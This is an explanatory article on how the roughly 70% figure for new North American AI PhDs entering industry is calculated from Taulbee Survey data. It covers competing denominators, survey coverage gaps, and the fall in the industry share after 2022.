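# The share of new North American AI PhDs who take industry jobs

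## Where the 70% figure comes from and how it is calculated

The industry share of new AI PhDs is the percentage of new artificial intelligence PhD graduates whose first job is at a company. The best-known figure for the United States and Canada is 70.7%, for 2022 graduates. Stanford University published it in April 2024, and writers on AI policy often cite it as evidence of a "brain drain", in which companies take AI researchers that universities need. The share has since fallen.

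The data behind the 70% figure come from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association (CRA) runs every year. CRA's members are about 200 computing departments, laboratories and professional societies in North America. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) republishes the survey's data on AI doctorates as percentages and charts in the AI Index, its yearly statistical report on AI, but does not collect these data itself.

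The survey found that 280 people who graduated in 2022 had company jobs. The industry share for that year is 70.7% or 77.3%, depending on which total people divide the 280 by. Much of the confusion about the figure comes from this difference, and some popular comparisons between years mix the two methods.

### The survey

The Computing Research Association (CRA) has run the Taulbee Survey for more than five decades. Its *CRA 2022 Taulbee Survey* reports the 52nd round, which includes the 2022 graduates. The survey's main purpose is to show computing departments how their field is doing, and the jobs of new PhDs are one of many topics it covers, along with enrolment, degrees, faculty salaries, research spending and student stipends. The CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* and the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) both describe it as the principal source on how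 many people earn computing PhDs in North America and where they go to work.

Each autumn the CRA surveys the departments of computer science, computer engineering and information that grant PhDs, rather than the graduates themselves. Each department reports a research specialty and a type of employer for everyone who received a PhD in the previous academic year. The specialty comes from a fixed list, which had 20 entries when two CRA survey specialists described the method in an appendix to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021*. "Artificial intelligence/machine learning" and "robotics/vision" are separate entries. In this statistic, an AI PhD is a new doctorate that the awarding department classes under AI or machine learning, and an industry job is whatever the department reports as one.

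Department staff report the data to the Computing Research Association (CRA). For the 2025 round, the CRA had each department name a "data liaison", who received the survey link and passed the sections on to suitable colleagues. The US Survey of Earned Doctorates instead questions new doctorate recipients themselves, more than 90% of whom answer, according to the National Academies. In 2022, 182 of the 297 departments the CRA approached replied, so the counts below include only graduates from those departments.

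The figure is already old by the time most people see it. "2022" means the academic year from July 2021 to June 2022. The CRA collects survey responses from autumn into winter and publishes the results in spring, and Stanford includes them in the following year's AI Index. The 2022 data therefore appeared in the AI Index in April 2024, almost two years after the last of those students graduated.

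### What Stanford reported, and the sum behind it

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* reports that 70.71% of the new AI PhDs of 2022 went into industry, 19.95% into academia and 0.76% into government. For 2011, it reports similar shares for industry (40.9%) and academia (41.6%). Stanford's summary of the chapter says that the migration of AI PhDs to industry "continues at an accelerating pace" and that a one-year rise of 5.3 percentage points indicated "an intensifying brain drain".

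The three percentages for 2022 add up to 91.42%. Stanford explains in a footnote that the rest are graduates who became self-employed or unemployed, or whose employment status was "other", as some do every year. The chart has no lines for these graduates, but Stanford still counts them in the total it divides by, which readers can check using a second chart on the same page.

That second chart has head-counts. For 2022 it shows 280 people going to industry and 79 to academia, out of 362 in the three sectors together, which leaves 3 for government. But 280 out of 362 is 77.3%, well above the headline figure. For 280 people to make up 70.71% of a group, the group must have

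280 ÷ 0.7071 ≈ 396 members.

The other two percentages fit the same total, since 79 ÷ 396 is 19.95% and 3 ÷ 396 is 0.76%. The neighbouring whole numbers do not fit (395 would give 70.89% for industry). So Stanford divided by 396, and the remaining 34 people (396 − 362) had an outcome other than a job in one of the three sectors.

The *wider base* is the 396 AI PhDs with a known outcome in the United States or Canada, including the self-employed, the unemployed and "other". The *three-sector base* is the 362 of them who took jobs in industry, academia or government. The wider base suits the question of what became of a year's graduates. The three-sector base is arguably better for showing how companies and universities divide the people they hire, since an unemployed graduate has gone to neither. A comparison between years is valid only if it uses the same base for both.

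It is unclear whether the wider base includes graduates who left North America. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2022* reported a dip in the industry share for 2020 and suggested that these emigrants might have affected the data, since their number had grown from 19 in 2019 to 32 in 2020. If they are in the base, they lower the share directly, because they count towards the total but not towards industry. If they are excluded, their leaving lowers the share only if they would have been more likely than their classmates to take industry jobs. The counts allow either reading, since the people in the wider base but outside the three sectors numbered 25 in 2019 and 35 in 2020, enough to include all the emigrants. However, the chart's title limits it to North America and the later footnote does not mention emigrants, which both suggest that they are excluded.

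### Both shares, year by year

The same calculation gives the wider base for any year in which Stanford published both a percentage and a count. In the table, the published shares for 2010 and 2019 come from the 2021 edition of the AI Index, the 2020 share from the 2022 edition, the 2021 share from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), and the 2011 and 2022 shares from the 2024 edition. The columns marked "calculated" contain values derived from the published numbers.

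| Cohort year | Went to industry (published) | Three-sector base (published) | Wider base (calculated) | Industry share, wider base (published) | Industry share, three-sector base (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 154 | 171 | 44.4% | 49.4% |
| 2011 | 64 | 134 | 154 | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| 2019 | 180 | 249 | 274 | 65.7% | 72.3% |
| 2020 | 153 | 219 | 254 | 60.2% | 69.9% |
| 2021 | 195 | 281 | 298 | 65.4% | 69.4% |
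| 2022 | 280 | 362 | 396 | 70.7% | 77.3% |

The 2011 row contains a small error by Stanford. The chart shows 64 people going to industry and 63 to academia, but the text gives 41.6% for academia and 40.9% for industry. Since 64 ÷ 154 is 41.6% and 63 ÷ 154 is 40.9%, either the chart or the text has the labels swapped. The 2023 edition has the same mismatch. The counts differ by only one person, so "roughly equal" is true either way.

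The choice of 2011 as the starting point matters a little more. The industry share was lower that year than in any other from 2010 to 2022, and starting there instead of in 2010 adds 3.5 points to the rise. The 2021 edition measured the rise from 2010, when the share was 44.4%, but the 2023 and 2024 editions measured it from 2011.

### Was the pace accelerating?

In the published percentages, the industry share was 65.7% in 2019, 60.2% in 2020, 65.4% in 2021, and 70.7% in 2022. It rose 5.3 points in 2022, compared with 5.2 points in 2021, so "accelerating" is accurate by only about a tenth of a point. The 2021 rise only returned the share to roughly its 2019 level.

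Calculated on the three-sector base, the share ends at the same level but follows a different path. It fell for two years, from 72.3% to 69.9% to 69.4%, and then rose by about 8 points. Such a sharp reversal in a single year is a poor basis for a claim about how fast the share is changing.

The claim is weaker over longer periods. On either base, the industry share rose by about 3 percentage points a year between 2011 and 2019, but by about 1.7 points a year between 2019 and 2022, even with a strong final year. Measured from 2010 instead of 2011, the earlier rise was about 2.4 points a year, still faster than the later one.

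The counts for the years missing from the table show that the share rose even less steadily than the table suggests. In 2012 the number going to industry rose from 64 to 101 while the number going to academia fell from 63 to 47, which raised the three-sector share from 47.8% to 65.6%. The share dropped to 56.1% the next year, recovered to 62.5% in 2014, and reached 68.1% in 2018. The net gain from 2012 to 2021 was under 4 points, so most of the rise between 2011 and 2022 came in two jumps, at either end of a long, uneven and rather flat stretch. Some of the smaller changes may mean very little because so few people were involved. In 2011 a single graduate was worth about two thirds of a percentage point. The government share is also sensitive to small numbers. It was steady at around 0.7% over five years in Stanford's 2024 text but 1.97% for 2020 in the 2022 edition, a difference of two or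 three people.

The class did grow in 2022, from 298 people to 396 on the wider base. Industry took 85 more than the year before, government took 1 more and academia took 5 fewer, while the self-employed, unemployed and "other" group grew by 17. Academia's share therefore fell from 28.2% to 20.0%. It took 79 new PhDs and would have needed about 112 to keep its share.

Universities and colleges hired 72 new AI PhDs in 2010 and 79 in 2022, and the number stayed between 42 and 84 in the intervening years. Over the same period, the number going to companies rose from 76 to 280. The academic share fell mostly because the total grew. Stanford HAI noted in its 2021 edition that academic hiring had stayed roughly level and that companies had absorbed most of the growth in PhDs.

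### The comparison with 2004

Eastwood wrote in *Study*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that roughly 70% of people with an AI PhD now get jobs in private industry, compared with 20% two decades ago. This is a different statistic from Stanford's 70.7%. The AI Index 2024 chart begins in 2010, so it has no figure for 2004.

Eastwood was summarising a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who put the industry share at 21% in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. The 2020 value matches the share on the three-sector base, where 153 out of 219 is 69.9%. Stanford's own percentage for 2020, which uses the wider base, was 60.2%.

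The share rose by at least 7 points between 2020 and 2022 on either base, so comparing "almost 70% in 2020" with "70.7% in 2022" would wrongly suggest little change. Comparing 21% in 2004 with 70.7% in 2022 also mixes two different series. If the 2004 figure uses the three-sector base too, it should be compared with 77.3% for 2022, but the *Science* article does not state the base or give head-counts for 2004.

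The survey's categories also changed: the CRA grouped AI and robotics as one specialty from 2004 to 2007 and made AI its own specialty in 2008. The 21% therefore probably covers AI and robotics graduates together, while the later figure covers only AI graduates. It seems safe to conclude that a much smaller share of graduates went to companies in 2004, but the exact size of the rise since then is less certain.

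The PhD share was one of several pieces of evidence the three researchers presented. According to Eastwood, they also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty had risen eightfold since 2006, that industry's models were on average 29 times larger than academia's, and that companies built 96% of the largest models in a given year and led on 91% of the benchmarks the researchers examined. The model and benchmark figures describe what companies build, so they do not depend on the Taulbee Survey or on the choice of base.

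### Other percentages in print

Several other values circulate for what looks like the same quantity. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, a chart on a site that republishes statistics, uses the three-sector base, which includes only graduates who found jobs in government, academia or industry. A companion page, *Total number of AI PhD graduates in US and Canada* (2024), is easier to misread because it calls its series a total, while its note excludes the self-employed, the unemployed and "other". Anyone who divides the 280 by that "total" will get 77.3% and may well conclude that Stanford miscalculated.

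A chart in *TIME* shows 73% for 2022 and lists the same survey as its source. The published counts don't produce 73% with either base, and it is unclear where the figure comes from.

The oddest figure is 48%. It appears in a garbled repost of *There's an AI brain drain in academia*, a January 2024 article from the technology news site TechCrunch. The repost gives the industry share as 44.4% in 2010 and "around 48%" in 2019. The headline of an automatic summary, Sumability's *AI Brain Drain* (2024), has "nearly half" of graduates going to industry. Both trace the figures to the AI Index 2021 or match them, but that edition put the 2019 share at 65.7%.

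The 48% also appears in the 2021 edition, as the relative increase in the industry share. The share rose from 44.4% to 65.7%, a gain of 21.3 percentage points, and 21.3 ÷ 44.4 is 48%. TechCrunch seems to have mistaken this growth rate for the new share. The mistake was easy to make because Stanford HAI wrote in its own web summary that the share "increased by 48%" without giving the start and end figures. Checking the academic share could have exposed the error. The summary of the TechCrunch piece correctly gives that share as falling to 24% in 2019, but if industry had taken 48%, more than a quarter of new AI PhDs would have gone to neither industry nor academia. The actual remainder that year was about a tenth.

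## What the survey leaves out and what its categories hide

The industry share covers only graduates of departments that answered the survey. In 2004, 83% of the departments the CRA approached replied. The response rate was down to 61% in 2022, the year of the 70.7% figure, and 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025 only because the CRA had cut its list of invited departments and schools from 314 to 226. The number of replies fell from 157 to 141, which would have been 45% of the old list.

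### Who answers

Response rates differ widely by type of department. The counts below come from Siek and Batten (2025), in *Taulbee Survey 2024*, except for the last row, which comes from the Computing Research Association. The survey has included information schools only since 2008.

| Survey year | US computer science | US computer engineering | US information | Canada | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
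| 2004 | 158 of 172 (92%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | – | 21 of 27 (78%) | 189 of 229 (83%) |
| 2022 | 146 of 205 (71%) | 7 of 35 (20%) | 15 of 23 (65%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 182 of 297 (61%) |
| 2024 | 129 of 210 (61%) | 3 of 38 (8%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 11 of 36 (31%) | 157 of 314 (50%) |
| 2025 | 120 of 176 (68%) | 2 of 15 (13%) | 11 of 16 (69%) | 8 of 19 (42%) | 141 of 226 (62%) |

The decline in survey response up to 2022 looks worse as a percentage than as a number of departments. From 2002 to 2023, between 171 and 195 departments replied each year, while the CRA's list grew from 225 to 314. The number of replies dropped clearly below that range only in 2024 and 2025.

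The survey has little data on Canada. The 11 Canadian departments that replied in 2024 awarded 116 of the 2,352 computing PhDs in the survey, about 5%, so a share for "the United States and Canada" is nearly a US share.

The response rate is also a poor guide to how many graduates the survey misses, because departments vary so much in size. The National Academies cite an estimate that the top fifth of computing PhD programs by prestige had about half of all grant-funded computing graduate students in 2017. If mostly large departments reply, 61% of departments could account for well over 61% of graduates. Federal data allow a rough check. The National Academies count more than 3,900 computing doctorates awarded by US institutions in 2023, while Taulbee departments, including those in Canada, reported 2,173 for 2022–23. But the federal count uses a wide definition of computing that includes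 bioinformatics and even digital arts, so the share of doctorates the survey covers in its own fields is higher than the ratio of those two numbers.

A more serious problem is that the replies are not a random sample. The Computing Research Association warned in its 2025 report that larger and more research-intensive departments may report more consistently than others, and that changes in who answers could account for part of any apparent trend. If one department with 20 AI PhDs in North America, 16 of them in company jobs, had not replied in 2024, the industry share for that year would have been 62.0% instead of 62.75%. Nineteen fewer departments replied in 2024 than in 2023.

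It is unclear whether this raises or lowers the AI figure. Large research departments may have closer ties to technology companies, but they presumably also train many of the professors.

To address this, the CRA began in 2025 to draw most of its trend charts from a fixed group of departments that reported the relevant data every year from 2020 to 2025. The group for doctorates has 63 departments. It is less typical than the full set of respondents, because 24% of them have more than 100 faculty members (counting postdocs and researchers), compared with 15% of all the departments that replied in 2025. The CRA reports the fixed group's employment results only for computing as a whole, so Stanford's AI shares, including the 70.7%, still come from a changing set of departments.

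### The 545 AI PhDs of 2024

Siek and Batten's report on the 2024 survey gives raw counts of new PhDs' jobs by specialty, which makes it possible to calculate how many graduates are missing from the data. Departments reported 545 new AI PhDs from July 2023 to June 2024. The "location unknown" column below is the total minus the graduates with a known location.

| Outcome | In the US or Canada | Elsewhere | Location unknown | Total |
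|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 288 | 9 | 11 | 308 |
| Academia | 145 | 13 | 2 | 160 |
| Government | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Self-employed, unemployed or "other" | 17 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| Unknown | 4 | 2 | 42 | 48 |
| Total | 463 | 24 | 58 | 545 |

For the same class, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives industry 62.75%, academia 31.59% and government 1.96%. All three percentages follow from the first column. Of the 463 graduates in the United States or Canada, 459 had a known outcome, and

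288 ÷ 459 = 62.75%.

In the same way, 145 ÷ 459 is 31.59% and 9 ÷ 459 is 1.96%. Other plausible totals don't reproduce Stanford's percentages. Keeping the four unknowns in the base would give 62.2% for industry, and counting known jobs in every country would give 62.0% (308 ÷ 497). So Stanford divided by the wider base, 459.

This shows that emigrants are not in that base for 2024. For 2022, we can only infer that they are excluded, because Stanford did not write out the formula in either edition.

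Leaving out emigrants makes little difference because there are so few. Among 2024 AI PhDs with a known location, 5% were outside North America. CRA's *Taulbee In-Depth* (2013) reports a share of about 11% for all computing PhDs in the surveys from 2006 to 2011.

The unknown outcomes matter more. Counting jobs in any country, departments knew that 308 of the 545 had gone to companies and did not know what had become of 48. If none of the 48 took a company job, industry's share of the whole class was

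308 ÷ 545 = 56.5%.

If all of them did, it was

(308 + 48) ÷ 545 = 65.3%.

Stanford's 62.75% is in the upper part of this range. It would be correct for the whole class if 34 of the 48 graduates with unknown outcomes, or 71%, had gone to companies, compared with 62% of their classmates with known outcomes. That is possible, since departments probably find it easier to keep track of people who stay in academia. But some of the 48 may have had no job to report. Whatever the 48 did, most of the AI PhDs in the survey went into industry.

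But the range allows only for gaps in the replies that the CRA received, not for departments that sent none or for PhDs whose specialty nobody recorded. There were 545 PhDs with no recorded specialty, coincidentally the same as the number of AI PhDs, and 406 of them also had no known job. Their exclusion makes the AI data look more complete than the survey as a whole. Only 9% of AI PhDs had an unknown outcome, compared with 27% of all computing PhDs, largely because PhDs with no recorded specialty cannot be counted under AI.

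AI accounted for 30% of the PhDs with a recorded specialty in 2024. If it also accounted for 30% of those with no recorded specialty, about 164 AI PhDs are missing from the count. Depending on what those graduates did, the industry share could be anywhere from roughly 43% to 73%. The extremes are very unlikely, because they require all or none of the missing graduates to have gone into industry, but the uncertainty is still too large to justify the second decimal place in "62.75%".

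The boundary of the AI specialty is less of a worry. Many researchers would count computer vision as part of AI, but the survey puts it in a separate "robotics/vision" specialty, which had 107 new PhDs in 2024. Of the 92 with a known outcome in North America, 60 (65%) went into industry. Adding this group to the AI class would make the class about a fifth larger but raise its industry share only from 62.75% to 63.2%.

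### What "industry" contains

Of the 288 AI PhDs who took company jobs in North America, departments reported 213 in research jobs, 59 in non-research jobs and 2 in industry postdocs (temporary research posts). The departments did not know the roles of the other 14.

If all 14 were researchers, 229 people went into industry research, or 49.9% of the 459 with a known outcome. If none were, the share is 46.8%. For anyone worried that research is moving out of universities, this share is arguably more relevant than 62.75%, because an AI PhD who takes a product or management job has left academic research without joining a company's research group.

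Each department decides which jobs count as research, often based on the job title. A "research engineer" and a "machine learning engineer" might do much the same work, but two departments could easily classify them differently.

The Computing Research Association also releases only aggregate, anonymous data, without employers' names. Its "industry" category covers banks, hospital suppliers and five-person start-ups as well as leading AI laboratories. A graduate who founds a company might be counted under industry or among the 8 self-employed, depending on how the department classifies the job.

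Older data from another source suggest the mix of employers is wide. Quartz's *The non-tech companies hiring PhDs from elite AI programs* uses data from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. It looks at 1,126 people who had graduated from the top 20 US AI PhD programs since 2014 and gone to work at publicly traded companies. Software and internet-focused businesses employed 62.5% of them, and the other employers included carmakers, big-box retailers and magazine publishers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had hired the most, 290, but only 24 of those were at DeepMind, its specialist AI company.

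That last number understates Alphabet's AI research, because Google also had research teams outside DeepMind. The data also leave out privately held companies, including most start-ups, and are some years old, so the proportions may be quite different now. Still, if more than a third of elite-program graduates who joined public companies went to firms outside software and the internet, it is unsafe to assume that "industry" means "the big AI labs".

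### What "academia" contains

Of the 145 AI PhDs who stayed in North American academia in 2024, the largest group, 62, became postdocs. Only 38 (8% of the 459) joined PhD-granting departments on the tenure track, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Another 21 were researchers, 15 had teaching posts, and 9 went to other computing departments, where some may also have been on the tenure track.

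These labels are somewhat loose. The Computing Research Association first gave departments written definitions of faculty roles, including "researcher" and "postdoctorate", in 2025. Before then, departments had only the labels to go by when they classified their own faculty, and they were probably no stricter about their graduates' new jobs.

Industry's share depends substantially on how postdocs are counted. The Taulbee Survey counts a postdoc as an academic job, while the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates counts it as further training and reports it separately. In the federal data that the National Academies cite for 2023, 69.5% of new computer and information science PhDs with definite employment plans were going into industry. This group made up 62% of the graduates, and another 16% had definite postdoc plans. If the two groups are combined, as in the Taulbee Survey, industry's share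 falls to about 55%.

The same adjustment can be made in reverse to the AI figures, by excluding postdocs. Without the 62 university postdocs and the 2 in industry, 286 of the remaining 395 AI PhDs of 2024 went to companies. That is 72.4%, almost ten points higher than the published share, though only the counting has changed. Either convention is reasonable, because a postdoc is a research job at a university but is also temporary, and many people take one while they look for something else.

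### After the first job

The survey does not follow people after their first job, so a postdoc who later joins a company is still counted under "academia". If half of the 62 graduates in the class of 2024 who took university postdocs ended up in industry, and nobody moved the other way, the industry share of that class would rise from 62.75% to 69.5%.

First-job data miss later moves into and out of academia. Stanford HAI reported that 7% of new faculty in 2022 came from industry, down from 13% in 2019. Its summary called them "new AI faculty", but the underlying chart covers all computing faculty. North American computing departments hired 915 people in 2022. If the 7% applies to all 915 hires, about 64 came from industry, almost the same as the 66 faculty members who left for nonacademic jobs that year.

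A graduate's first job also depends on that year's hiring market. In 2020 and 2021, many universities froze hiring while many technology companies expanded fast, so some people who would have become faculty may have gone to companies. The National Academies found it difficult to draw strong conclusions from the employment data for 2021 to 2023, which includes the class of 2022.

The survey also misses joint appointments. Departments put each graduate in a single category, so someone who splits the week between a university and a company is counted under only one. The total is still right, but a graduate counted under industry may also work at a university and supervise students there.

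The survey also leaves out AI researchers whose doctorates are in fields such as statistics, physics or neuroscience, and those with no doctorate. Even within computing, a specialist in programming languages or computer hardware who joins an AI company does not count as an AI PhD.

Federal degree statistics do not solve this. Very few universities use the official code for AI degrees, which has existed since 2016. For its 2026 edition, Stanford HAI instead used a White House list of AI-related majors, and found about 6,030 new US PhDs in software-related subjects in 2024 and 9,550 in hardware-related ones. Those majors include applied mathematics, electrical engineering and condensed matter physics, and many of the graduates will never work on AI. The number of people entering AI research with a doctorate is surely somewhere between the Taulbee count of 545 and the 15,000 or so counted this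 way.

The survey leaves out graduates of universities outside North America. When a company in California hires someone with a doctorate from Cambridge or Tsinghua, the hire changes neither the number of industry hires nor the total that number is divided by.

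## What happened after 2022 and how AI compares with the rest of computing

Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from 70.7% for the class of 2022 to 62.75% for the class of 2024, while academia's share rose from 20.0% to 31.6%. Companies hired about the same number of AI PhDs each year, but the class grew and most of the extra graduates went to universities. The counts below come from Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, which reports the classes of 2023 and 2024.

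| Cohort year | Industry | Academia | Government (calculated) | Three-sector base | Industry share, three-sector base (calculated) | Industry share, wider base (published) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77.3% | 70.7% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 71.6% | – |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65.2% | 62.75% |

From 2010 to 2022 the academic number never went above 84, so 103 and 145 are both well outside the earlier range.

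Industry's share fell about 8 points from 2022 to 2024 on the wider base and about 12 on the three-sector base. The fall looks smaller on the wider base because the number of graduates counted only there dropped from 34 to 17, so they lowered industry's share more in 2022 than in 2024.

### Stanford's wording in 2026

The 2026 edition is inconsistent on this point. One of its chapter highlights, which Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) repeats on the web, states that the number of new AI PhDs grew by 22% while the share going to industry "has stayed flat". The number going to industry stayed flat, but the share fell because 288 is a smaller share of a larger class.

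The main text describes a fall in the industry share from 77% to 65%. Those percentages are based on three sectors, but the percentage chart beside them uses the wider base and ends at 62.75%. The 22% growth in the class, from 362 to 442, is also based on three sectors. On the wider base, the class grew by 16%, from 396 to 459.

Of the 80 additional PhDs in the three sectors, 66 went to academia, 8 to industry and 6 to government, so the highlight's next statement, "All of the growth has gone to academia", is nearly right. Academia's share grew by a bit more than half, rather than "nearly doubling since 2022" as stated in the main text. The number of people going to academia did nearly double, from 79 to 145.

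Stanford concludes that the data challenge the narrative of an "exodus of experts" or a "brain drain". Two years earlier, the 2024 edition had taken a one-year rise in the same series as a sign of "an intensifying brain drain". The newer reading is better supported, because the academic number rose two years running and reached a record. But first jobs are weak evidence about an exodus, which would mean people leaving universities where they already work. Faculty departures are better evidence. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that moves to industry made up 7.5% of the faculty losses departments reported for 2025, against 39% for retirement and 38% for jobs at other universities. Those figures cover all of computing, so losses to industry could be worse in AI.

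### Could the fall be chance?

With a few hundred graduates a year, some movement in the share is just luck. A rough test treats the two classes as random samples of 396 and 459 people and asks how far apart their shares would typically be if nothing had changed. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.7071 × 0.2929 ÷ 396 + 0.6275 × 0.3725 ÷ 459) ≈ 0.032,

or 3.2 percentage points. The fall of 8.0 points is about 2.5 times that. Chance alone would produce a gap this large, in one direction or the other, about once in 75 tries. Academia's rise is harder to put down to luck: 11.6 points, with a standard error of 3.0.

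The test is only a rough guide, because it assumes random samples, and these graduates are everyone the responding departments reported. Graduates of the same department also share advisers and recruiters, so their choices are probably correlated, and 459 people provide less information than 459 independent draws. If this clustering doubled the variance, the fall in industry's share would be only 1.75 standard errors, which most statisticians would not call clear evidence. The rise in academia's share would still be 2.8 standard errors.

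The formula also does not account for changes in which departments answered the survey. Fewer departments answered in 2024 than in 2023, but Siek and Batten had doctoral data from 125 US computer science departments, up from 115.

Still, the absent departments would need to have had many graduates to explain the whole fall. Bringing the 2024 share back up to 70.7% would take about 125 more AI PhDs with known outcomes, all in company jobs. If only 80% of them had gone to companies, it would take about 390, almost as many as the 2024 share is actually based on.

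### Computing as a whole

Industry's share of new PhDs fell about as much across computing as in AI. The share of all new computing PhDs who took jobs in North American industry was 62.5% for 2022, which Hazenbush (2024) called a near record in *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment*. It fell to 57.5% for 2023 and, in Siek and Batten's report, to 54.3% for 2024. Academia's share rose over the same period from a record low of 25.8% to 30.6% and then 38.7%.

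The industry share fell 8.2 points in two years for computing as a whole and 8.0 points for AI. The true fall for computing may be larger, because the CRA seems to have changed which graduates its percentages are based on. The industry and academic shares add up to about 88% in 2022 and 2023 but to 93% in 2024, most likely because the earlier percentages included graduates who had left North America and the 2024 ones did not. Adding the 110 emigrants with known jobs back into the 2024 base, and removing 39 people whose type of job was unknown, gives an industry share of 52.0%.

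The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, part of the report on the 2025 survey, has a second series, based on a fixed group of 63 departments.

| Cohort year | All responding departments, jobs in North American industry | Fixed group, industry jobs in any country |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.5% | 63.1% |
| 2023 | 57.5% | 60.0% |
| 2024 | 54.3% | 54.8% |
| 2025 | – | 61.4% |

The columns differ because they count different PhDs and jobs. The first covers whichever US and Canadian departments replied that year and counts only company jobs in North America. The second covers a fixed group of US departments and counts company jobs anywhere. Both still fell by almost the same amount between 2022 and 2024. Since the departments in the second column stay the same, this is the best evidence that the fall was real, at least for computing in general.

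Most of this change reversed in 2025, when industry's share in the fixed group rose by 6.6 points and academia's fell from 40.1% to 33.1%. The full set of departments moved the same way. Among computing PhDs of 2024 with a known outcome, 921 of 1,711 (53.8%) went to companies in any country. In 2025, 981 of 1,589 did (61.7%).

There is no 2025 figure for AI. The CRA's 2025 report ranks the specialties of new PhDs but does not break down their jobs by specialty, and Stanford's series ends with the class of 2024. AI's published share was about 8 points above the fixed group's in both 2022 and 2024. If that gap held, about 69% of the AI PhDs of 2025 took industry jobs, close to the 2022 peak. This is a guess from two data points, but it suggests that 62.75% may not be the current share.

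The gap between AI and other fields is a bit wider than these comparisons suggest, because AI PhDs make up a large part of the computing total. Siek and Batten's counts for 2024 make it possible to separate AI PhDs from the rest. On Stanford's wider base, 62.75% of AI PhDs went to industry, compared with 52.8% of other computing PhDs (575 of 1,090).

Even so, hardware and architecture, not AI, sent the largest share of its graduates to companies in 2024, with 26 of 34, or 76%. Information systems (36 of 52) and software engineering (33 of 48) were both at 69%, and operating systems was at 65%. Fields such as theory (46%), human-computer interaction (43%) and computing education, where 1 graduate of 27 went to a company, lower the average for the rest of computing. The groups are small and the figures cover a single year, so the exact order means little. AI stands out for its size, having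 supplied a third of all the computing PhDs who went into North American industry.

### What graduates themselves report

Unlike the CRA's survey, the US Survey of Earned Doctorates does not depend on which computing departments choose to respond. However, its published tables group computer and information sciences together and do not list AI separately. Most of the figures below come from successive editions of one table, the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans by sex*.

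In 2022, 71.0% of the graduates with definite jobs were going to industry. This looks almost identical to Stanford's 70.7% for AI, but the match is a coincidence, because the federal percentage leaves out postdocs. Of all the graduates who answered, 62.7% had a definite job and 16.4% had a definite postdoc. Industry's share of the two groups together was

(0.710 × 62.7) ÷ (62.7 + 16.4) = 56.3%.

The same sum works for the later editions.

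| Year | Definite job | Definite postdoc | Still seeking work or study | Industry share of jobs | Industry share of jobs and postdocs (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 62.7% | 16.4% | 18.6% | 71.0% | 56.3% |
| 2023 | 62.0% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 69.5% | 55.2% |
| 2024 | 56.5% | 19.6% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 46.8% |

The fall to 2024 also appears in a separate survey that uses a different method. With postdocs included, the fall is more than 9 percentage points, nearly all of it in the last year. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics surveys people around the time they finish their PhDs, when about a fifth are still looking for jobs, while departments answer the Taulbee Survey some months later. If many of those still looking went on to join companies, the federal figures understate industry's share.

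Postdocs, which are temporary research posts, account for only part of the growth in academic jobs. Based on the percentages in the federal data, about 118 more computing graduates had postdocs lined up in 2024 than in 2022, and about 127 more had other academic jobs, roughly 71 of them on the tenure track.

Industry's share of non-postdoc jobs fell in every field between 2022 and 2024, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postgraduation trends*, which covers only graduates staying in the United States. The share fell from 73.7% to 65.4% in computing, and it fell further in mathematics and statistics (from 62.7% to 49.5%) and in biology (from 66.5% to 51.9%). An explanation that applies only to AI, such as universities winning back AI researchers, would not explain the declines in other fields.

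The same series has had swings this large before, and much larger ones. In 1999, 54.8% of computing PhDs with non-postdoc jobs went into industry, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Employment sector of research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments*. The share was down to 38.9% in 2004, a few years after the dot-com crash, and up to 62.3% by 2007. This makes 2004 a poor starting point for the popular comparison in which industry's share of AI PhDs rises from about 20% to about 70%. If AI followed the rest of computing, some of that rise was a recovery from an unusually bad year for company hiring.

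### Possible causes

The simplest explanation for the fall is that 2022 was an exceptional year. In the Associated Press story *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills*, Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) write that hiring surged during the pandemic and that software job postings on the site Indeed peaked in early 2022. The class of 2022 was finishing around that time. However, the story is about computing graduates in general, and most of the people it describes have bachelor's degrees and face a different job market from people with PhDs in machine learning.

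Layoffs at technology companies also fit the timing, but they don't fit the AI counts very well. Companies hired 280 new AI PhDs when the share peaked and 288 two years later, so weaker demand could at most have stopped the number from growing with the graduating class. Layoffs fit the figures for computing as a whole better, since the federal percentages imply that about 880 graduates were heading for industry in 2022 and about 800 in 2024.

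University hiring also rose and fell with the academic share. In a fixed group of 89 departments, the Computing Research Association counted 915 assistant professors in 2020, about 1,180 at the 2024 peak, and 1,100 in 2025. But few new PhDs get these jobs directly. Among assistant professors hired in 2025 whose previous position is known, 17% came straight from a doctorate and 38% from a postdoc. New PhDs filled three quarters of the postdoc openings, so the number of postdoc positions probably affects the first-job figures more than the number of professorships does.

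That number depends partly on research grants, so a change in funding could have contributed to the dip or the rebound. Neither the CRA nor the federal statistics centre links the dip or the rebound to funding, and their employment tables could not show whether funding played a part.

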